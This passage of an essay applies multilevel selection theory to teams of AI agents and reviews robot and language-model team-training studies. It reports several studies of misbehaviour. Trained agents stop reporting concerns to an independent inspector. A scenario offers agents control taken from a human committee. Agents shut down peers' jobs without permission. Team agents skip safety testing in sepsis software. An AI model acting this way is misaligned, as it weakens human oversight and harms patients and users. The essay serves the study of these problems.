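Relatedness here is the slope of the line that predicts workers' p from the queen's. Suppose the effect is 0.4 and the variance is 0.25. With a relatedness of 0.5, the expected change is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.05. Low relatedness slows selection without changing its direction. With a relatedness of 0.1, the expected change is 0.01, and with none it is zero.

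This may help to explain why, in many lineages with a complete division into castes, queens later evolved to mate with several males. The division itself has evolved only in lineages whose queens mated with a single male, which makes the members of a colony as closely related as possible. Twyman and Gardner reason that once workers are sterile, relatedness can fall without creating selection within the colony. Mating with several males can then spread if it benefits the colony, for instance by giving the queen enough sperm to produce a larger workforce. Their proofs do not explain how sterile castes first evolved.

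Twyman and Gardner also handle IV differently, by introducing a complete variant colony, as if it had migrated from elsewhere, so the right genotypes are already together. They suggest that this approach might also make IV and VI hold for groups with repression of competition, but it does so for only one generation. In our example of pairs, if 1% of pairs consisted entirely of variants, the variants' share would rise to about 1.5%. But if their offspring then paired at random, most would have resident partners and the variants would decline again. IV and VI would therefore keep holding only if successful combinations stayed together.

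Colonies like those in the model are also rare. Biologists have described a single queen completely monopolizing reproduction only in some stingless bees and some ants. In many species of ants, bees and wasps, workers can lay eggs that develop into males, and ant colonies often have several queens. Either condition brings back selection within the colony, and Twyman and Gardner conclude that all six correspondences then fail.

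### The objection from contextual analysis

The biologist George Williams distinguished a herd of fleet deer from a fleet herd of deer. If each deer runs fast to save itself, the herd is also fast, but only as a by-product. Okasha and Paternotte object that Price's split loses this distinction, because the between-group term can be positive even when no member affects another.

They consider an alternative called contextual analysis, which uses a regression to separate the effect of an individual's own genes from the effect of its group:

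w = constant + β₁ × own p + β₂ × group's mean p + error

β₁ measures how fitness changes with an individual's own p in groups of the same composition. β₂ measures how the fitness of individuals with the same p changes with the composition of their group. The individual part of selection is β₁ times the variance of p among individuals, and the group part is β₂ times the variance of the group means.

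In group A, the carrier's fitness is 0.8 lower than its neighbor's, so β₁ is −0.8. A non-carrier's fitness is 0.8 higher in group A than in group B, and group A's mean p is 0.5 higher, so β₂ is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. The variance of p is 0.1875 across individuals and 0.0625 across group means. Multiplying each coefficient by its variance gives an individual part of −0.15 and a group part of +0.10. The total is still −0.05, but Price's equation splits it differently, into −0.10 within groups and +0.05 between groups.

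Two herds of four deer show why the choice matters. One herd has three fast deer and the other has one; the rest are slow. Fast deer have a fitness of 1.2 and slow deer 0.8 in both herds. In a second version, limited pasture holds each herd's average fitness at 1. Fast deer then have a fitness of 1.1 and slow deer 0.7 in the faster herd, compared with 1.3 and 0.9 in the slower one.

| Case | Price: between groups | Price: within groups | Contextual: group part | Contextual: individual part |
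|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups A and B | +0.05 | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| The same groups, with competition repressed | +0.05 | 0 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Herds in which speed helps only its owner | +0.025 | +0.075 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Herds with limited pasture | 0 | +0.075 | −0.025 | +0.10 |

The third row supports Okasha and Paternotte, since Price's method attributes a quarter of the change to group selection although no deer affects another. The fourth row supports the opposite view. Gardner, in *More on the genetical theory of multilevel selection*, criticizes contextual analysis for finding group selection even when all groups are equally fit. He argues that it measures how individuals fare in different groups, not how groups fare against one another. He also thinks Price's method should be able to find group selection in traits that are not social, because its purpose is to separate selection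 that can produce group adaptation from selection that undermines it.

Gardner and Grafen recommended Price's between-group term as the best definition of group selection because it drives group adaptation in their proofs. Okasha and Paternotte show that the proofs do not settle which definition is best. If one accepts their defense of IV and counts every conceivable gene, as Grafen does, the correspondences all hold if and only if the members of each group have equal fitness. Either method can express this condition, and the two agree completely in the second row of the table, where competition is repressed.

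This result makes repression of competition, rather than clonality, the clearest case of group adaptation. Genetically identical individuals might still differ in expected success if some received more help than others. Their actual genes would not change in frequency, but a made-up genetic score that differed between them could. If only genes actually present count, clonality becomes the clearer case. Suppose groups of four are AAAA, BBBB or AABB, with the first two types equally common and equally fit, and the mixed groups fitter. The groups then differ in fitness but neither gene changes in frequency, so V fails even if competition is repressed. Okasha and Paternotte do not say which way of counting is better.

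The regression in contextual analysis cannot separate individual effects from group effects if every herd consists entirely of fast deer or entirely of slow ones, because an individual's p then always equals its group's mean. If the herds are clonal and fitness depends only on speed, all six correspondences hold, although the deer do nothing for one another. Okasha and Paternotte say that in such a case the correspondences hold for the wrong reason. Sober and Wilson, whose version of the example uses zebras, avoid the problem by denying that a herd is a group with respect to running speed, since no zebra's speed affects another's fitness.

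Okasha and Paternotte propose asking what would happen if some members had different genes. If a slow deer in a fast herd would do worse than its companions, the herd is only a collection of well-designed deer. If it would do equally well, some mechanism gives the members a common fate, and the herd meets Williams's standard for group adaptation. The objection therefore leaves the theorems intact but limits what they can establish, because observing that a group's members are identical and equally successful is not enough to show that selection designed the group.

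## Which predictions hold for AI collectives

An AI collective is a set of AI agents, either copies of one model or different models, that work on a shared task. Gardner and Grafen's proofs apply to groups whose success determined what later groups were like, so their relevance to an AI collective depends on how it came about. The most important factors are whether anyone scored the collective as a whole and whether a member could gain by making its teammates do worse.

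For groups, correspondences I, II and III cover populations that selection will not change, and V gives the direction of change when groups differ. IV and VI require that some variant can spread whenever groups are suboptimal. The table is our own mapping of these predictions onto four kinds of collective.

| Collective | Biological counterpart | Predictions that survive | Predictions that fail |
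|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model, updated on a team score | Clonal groups | All six, if selection compares whole models | IV and VI can fail when training moves in small steps |
| Separately trained agents that share a team reward | Groups with repression of competition | I, II, III and V | IV and VI |
| Agents with rewards of their own | Groups with competition between members | None in general | Any of the six can fail, and training can favor behavior that harms the team |
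| Teams assembled at deployment from models never scored as a team | None, because no selection between groups has taken place | None | The proofs do not apply |

The mapping assumes that one team's behavior does not affect another team's score. The limits of gradient descent and reinforcement learning also apply to teams. For example, the covariance in V gives the exact change only when training follows the replicator equation.

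### Why identical weights are not enough

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 120-billion-parameter language model to work together as a company. One copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists, and all of them share files and a message board. The organization receives a single score for each attempt at a task, and the training update gives every copy's words equal credit for that score. The copies have the same weights and differ only in context, which includes their role, the messages they have received and the work they have done so far.

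The weights are more like a single genotype than the gene pool Zarov and colleagues compare them to, because a gene pool contains rival variants, whereas the organization has only one set of weights at a time. Training instead acts on variation in how the same organization might approach a task.

This method combines identical weights with a team score, and the clonal result needs both. Suppose two copies of a model can help each other, and helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the other copy 3. Each copy earns 2 points if both always help and nothing if neither does. When developers train on the sum of the two rewards, each act of helping adds 2 to the score, so helping becomes more likely. But if they credit each copy's actions only with that copy's own reward, each act of helping counts as −1, so helping becomes less likely and both copies end up worse off, even though they are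 identical.

Natural selection on pairs of clones would favor helping whether or not the clones share a reward, because selection acts on whole genotypes and a clone with a genotype for helping always has a partner that helps too. A policy gradient instead measures the effect of changing one copy's action while the other's stays fixed. Identical weights therefore do not prevent conflict in reinforcement learning unless the copies also share the reward.

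Identical weights also don't guarantee identical behavior. This is not an obstacle in itself, since the cells of a body specialize despite having the same genes. But selection can only have favored what a team did under the conditions in which it was scored. If a developer later gives the copies new roles, conflicting instructions or different memories, the team's earlier scores become weaker evidence of how it will perform.

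Too little difference between copies can also be a problem. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that had to divide themselves between services with limited capacity. Up to eight requests could succeed, but agents that choose independently with the same probabilities can average at most 7.40 successes. The researchers gave the nine agents either the same random number or different numbers, which let otherwise identical agents make different choices. In two models, the agents chose each service about as often with the same number as with different numbers, yet the groups' results differed markedly.

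### Deployed copies and sterile workers

Thousands of copies of a released model may do their work and then stop, leaving the stored weights unchanged. Later models descend from those weights, so the copies resemble an ant colony's sterile workers and the weights resemble its queen. In Twyman and Gardner's proof, differences between workers create no selection within the colony because workers leave no descendants. The copies leave none either, so no copy can spread by displacing others, however much their contexts and memories differ. The copies are even more like a body's non-reproductive cells, and the weights like its reproductive cells, because each copy has exactly the stored weights.

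AI collectives resemble ant colonies less closely in how selection acts between colonies. An ant colony's work affects how many daughter colonies its queen produces. A company, however, may retire a model whose copies work well, or build on one whose copies work badly, for reasons of cost or safety. Many teams may also run on the same stored weights. Differences in success between those teams create no selection among weights, because that selection requires competing checkpoints.

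Developers may train the next model on the conversations users rated most highly, in which case some copies contribute to its weights and others do not. A habit that gets a copy's conversations chosen could then spread even if it makes other copies less useful, much as a worker bee can spread its genes by laying its own eggs.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes systems like today's large language models as "persistence without descent", since developers retrain and update them but the systems do not reproduce. On this view, such a system is like a single colony that changes over time and has no queen. This fits a commercial model that one company keeps updating well. It fits models with freely available weights less well, because other developers train many separate descendants from them.

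### A team that no single agent can improve

Now suppose that two agents have separate weights but always receive the same reward. Each chooses A or B without knowing the other's choice:

| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses A | 10 | 0 |
| Agent chooses B | 0 | 6 |

Neither agent can gain at the other's expense, so competition is fully repressed. But if both choose B and one switches to A, the reward falls from 6 to 0, and training will undo the switch. Prediction IV fails because the team is suboptimal, yet no change to a single agent would spread. Prediction VI fails because the team is not optimal, even though nothing is changing it and no change to a single agent could improve it.

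As in the earlier example of resident and variant pairs, the better choice spreads only if it is already common enough. If an agent's partner chooses A with probability p, choosing A earns 10p points on average and choosing B earns 6(1 − p), so the agent shifts toward A only if p is above 0.375. Two agents that both start by choosing A 50% of the time average 5 points from A and 3 from B, so they move toward A. If both start by choosing A 30% of the time, they average 3 points from A and 4.2 from B, so they move toward B and stay there.

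Identical weights solve this problem only if training can make large changes. A new model that always chooses A earns 10 as soon as two copies of it play together, so a developer who compares whole models will keep it. Small updates do not get there. If each copy independently chooses A with probability q, the average reward is

10q² + 6(1 − q)²

The slope of the average is 32q − 12, which is negative below q = 0.375. Raising q from 0 to 0.1 lowers the average from 6 to 4.96, so training pushes q back down.

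Communication can remove the barrier. Suppose one copy announces its choice and the other makes the same choice. If the first announces A a tenth of the time, the average reward rises from 6 to 6.4, and training makes A more common from the start. This works only if the second copy already tends to follow announcements. A team's message board can therefore affect which improvements training reaches, as well as how efficiently the team works.

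### Credit assignment and parameter sharing

A shared reward measures how well the team did but doesn't identify which member was responsible, which engineers call the credit assignment problem. Suppose nine agents make independent and equally variable contributions to a team's score. An agent that does better still raises the score by the full amount of its improvement, so V gives the right direction on average. But each agent accounts for only a ninth of the variance in the score, so training needs many more attempts to detect what one agent did well.

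One response is to estimate each agent's contribution, for example by comparing the team's score with what it would have scored without that agent. Another is to reward each role separately as well. In *Stronger-MAS* (2025), an agent's reward is

α × team reward + local reward

When one agent writes a program and another writes tests for it, the team reward is the share of a trusted set of tests that the program passes. Local rewards make the signal clearer, but they can also reintroduce competition. In the helping example, if the local reward is an agent's own payoff, each act of helping changes that agent's total reward by 2α − 1, so training favors helping only if α is above 0.5.

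Better credit assignment does not solve the coordination problem. In the game above, even a perfect estimate would show that the team loses 6 points when one agent switches from B to A on its own.

Parameter sharing, in which all roles use the same weights, has a better chance. Every role learns from all of the team's attempts, and a change to the weights reaches every member at once, as a mutation does in a clonal group. But an update that improves one role may make another worse. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) compared shared and separate weights using an 8-billion-parameter model, with one role searching for information and another writing the answer. Shared weights did slightly better early in training, but separate weights then overtook them, and the gap kept growing.

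Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, also found that separate weights usually learned faster and reached a higher peak. They traced part of the difference to how training averaged the loss. Each output counted equally regardless of length, so on math problems the role that settled the final answer had a disproportionate influence on the shared weights, because it wrote much less than the others. When they corrected for length in one run, the shared weights learned almost as fast as separate ones. Equal rewards therefore do not give all roles equal influence on the next version of a model. In biological terms, some roles have more reproductive value than would be expected from their numbers.

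### Experiments with robot teams

The most direct evidence comes from simulated robots. In *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) evolved teams of ten robots that pushed tokens to one side of an arena. Each robot's genome set the connections of a small neural network that controlled its wheels. A team consisted of either clones or robots with different genomes, and the researchers selected either the best individuals or the best teams. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times on each of three tasks, with 100 teams and 300 generations per run.

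When the robots in a team were clones, selecting individuals rather than teams made no detectable difference in any task. This is consistent with the prediction that selection within a clonal team has no effect. However, the design partly guaranteed this result, because a robot's chance of reproducing was proportional to its score, so a team's chance equaled the sum of its members' chances. The researchers also found no difference when they bred only from the top 30%, which removes that guarantee.

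One task tested what happens when robots can gain at their team's expense. A single robot could push a small token, but a large one needed at least two robots. A small token earned its carrier 1 point, while a large one earned every member of the team 1 point, including those that had not helped. Robots that worked on large tokens therefore fell behind teammates that collected small ones. When the researchers selected individuals from mixed teams, the robots evolved to collect most of the small tokens and very few of the large ones. Under the other three combinations, teams collected a larger share of the large tokens than of the small ones. This supports the prediction that agents with rewards of their own can evolve away from what is best for the team.

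Mixed teams under team selection correspond to separately trained agents with a shared reward. They concentrated on large tokens, as expected when members cannot gain at each other's expense. But they performed worst of all when the arena contained only small tokens, because a team's performance was an unreliable guide to how good each robot was. Selecting individuals solved this credit assignment problem.

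When the arena contained only large tokens, the best clonal teams scored up to 70% higher than mixed teams. Mixed teams still did worse after the researchers gave points only to the robots that moved each token and also equalized the number of genomes they tested. Waibel and colleagues suggest that a robot in a mixed team must coordinate with nine different partners that change every generation. In the proofs, IV and VI can likewise fail when successful combinations break up, but the experiment did not test either correspondence directly. Inheritance was also much less faithful than Grafen assumes, since mutation flipped an average of about 13 of the 256 bits in each new genome.

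*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) later covered groups between these extremes. Robots in groups of eight could either keep the reward for a food item or give a different reward to the other seven. The experiment combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit and followed 20 populations in each case for 500 generations. Sharing spread whenever relatedness was greater than the ratio of cost to benefit, as Hamilton's rule predicts.

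This test of Hamilton's rule also shows why the group theorems do not extend to partial relatives. Sharing an item reduced the sharer's reward by three quarters of the amount others gained, so each shared item would have raised the group's total reward. Yet at a relatedness of about 0.25, sharing almost disappeared. The groups therefore did not evolve as if to maximize their joint success, even though some members were clones of one another.

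*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports a similar contrast for pairs. Robots paired with clones evolved to help often, but in all ten simulations, those paired with unrelated partners helped less than expected by chance.

### Language models trained as teams

Genomes reproduced in the robot experiments, whereas language-model training adjusts one set of weights or a few. Even so, Zarov and colleagues' results are broadly what one would expect from a team score. Over 200 training steps, the model's average on 16 benchmarks outside its training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, counting both single-agent and team attempts. The share of team attempts in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%, and the share in which one member reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%.

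These results illustrate the prediction but do not test it. Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparison group on individual rewards or a single agent with the same computing power. They also penalized organizations for hiring fewer specialists than they could have and individual copies for misusing tools, so the score did not measure team performance alone. A single agent that could write as much text as a whole team achieved about four fifths of the team's gain but took about three times as long.

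Zarov and colleagues found that the model became less cooperative in one game as training progressed. Eight copies played a stag hunt, in which each chooses between a "stag" that pays only if at least six choose it and a "hare" that always pays 4 tokens. The share choosing stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the copies increasingly justified their choice by citing the risk that others would not join in. This doesn't contradict the clonal result, since the copies were never scored on this game during training. But it means that success as a team on some tasks is poor evidence of cooperation on others.

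Enforcement had a larger effect than shared weights in another game, where copies could contribute to a common fund. Without punishment, contributions peaked at 81% of what the copies had, fell to 31%, and then recovered to about half. When copies could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training. Policing in honeybee colonies has a similar effect, although it evolved, whereas the researchers built punishment into the game.

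Training on a team score can also fail to preserve important behavior that the score does not reward. In a simulated scenario, agents could take control from a human committee or report their concerns to an independent inspector. They never took control. They contacted the inspector in every run at training step 50, but in at most 7% of runs from step 100 onward. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, though their experiments cannot establish the cause. A trait that does not covary with the score can still change by chance, or because it depends on the same weights as something that training rewards.

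Zeng and colleagues came closer to a controlled test. They trained teams in 36 combinations of three team types, two subjects (mathematics and programming), three model sizes, and shared or separate weights. They compared each team with a single model that had been trained alone and then placed in every role of the same team structure. If training on a team score produces skills that depend on teammates, the trained teams should do better.

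Training a team of agents usually worked no better than training one model alone. This was true both when several agents voted and when a planner coordinated several workers. The exception was a pair of agents with separate weights, one of which wrote answers while the other decided whether to send them back. On math problems with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, training raised this pair's accuracy from 28.7% to 57.6%, while a model trained alone reached 49.9% with a single answer.

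The evaluator learned to send back unfinished answers, and the writer learned to finish an answer right away if it was probably correct and on a later turn if not. In the A/B game, agents with separate weights can get stuck because every partial change makes the team worse. Here, sending back an unfinished answer rarely lost the team a correct one, so each agent could improve without waiting for the other. The evidence is limited, because Zeng and colleagues ran each combination only once, and letting the single model write a longer answer removed most of the team's advantage at the two larger sizes.

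### Teams first assembled at deployment

A developer can also run several copies of a finished model as a team without having trained them as one. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared such teams with a single agent running on the same model. A project manager divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message one another. In one task, they built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and even treating only the 27 needed to reach 95% would have cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

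With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A single agent's behavior was therefore a poor guide to how a team of copies of the same model would behave.

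Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system, to notice harm and to try to fix it. Across the five models, the average gap was 24 points, but it fell to 4 after the researchers accounted for these three behaviors. The statistical link was weaker for news recommendations. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system raised the sepsis score by 26 points, and adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32.

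The experiment illustrates why identical weights are not enough, but it does not test the group theorems, because no teams were trained or selected. It also does not show that the teams were less successful overall, because the two goals conflicted and a team that caught fewer cases usually spent less. A developer who selected teams for low cost could make the problem worse, even though the group would still be adapting to its score.

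*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user, in 77 scenarios where the users competed for a shared resource such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In the budget scenarios with Claude Opus 5, a single agent that served everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result, teams that could exchange messages achieved 30%, and teams that could not communicate achieved 7%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%.

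These agents had conflicting goals, as agents with their own rewards might, but the goals came from users' instructions and no reward changed the agents' weights. The study therefore illustrates how such groups can fail but does not test what training would do to them. Conflict does not seem to have been the main problem, since the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to 16. Agents running some other models often shut down or reduced a peer's jobs without permission, and the group usually did better when they did.

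Access to information also mattered, since the single agent received every user's request while team members had to learn about other users' requests. In the clinic, the team's disadvantage was much smaller for three of the five models when each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call. Instructions could also remove the disadvantage. Opus 5 teams went from succeeding in 70.5% of cases to 95.3% after the researchers told agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending a call. The single agent succeeded in 84.3% without these instructions.

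If developers try out many arrangements of a team's roles, instructions and communication channels and keep the best, they begin to select between teams. Later teams can inherit the selected arrangement even if the weights never change. The group-level predictions could then apply to the arrangement, provided that developers copy it faithfully and keep judging teams by the same score.
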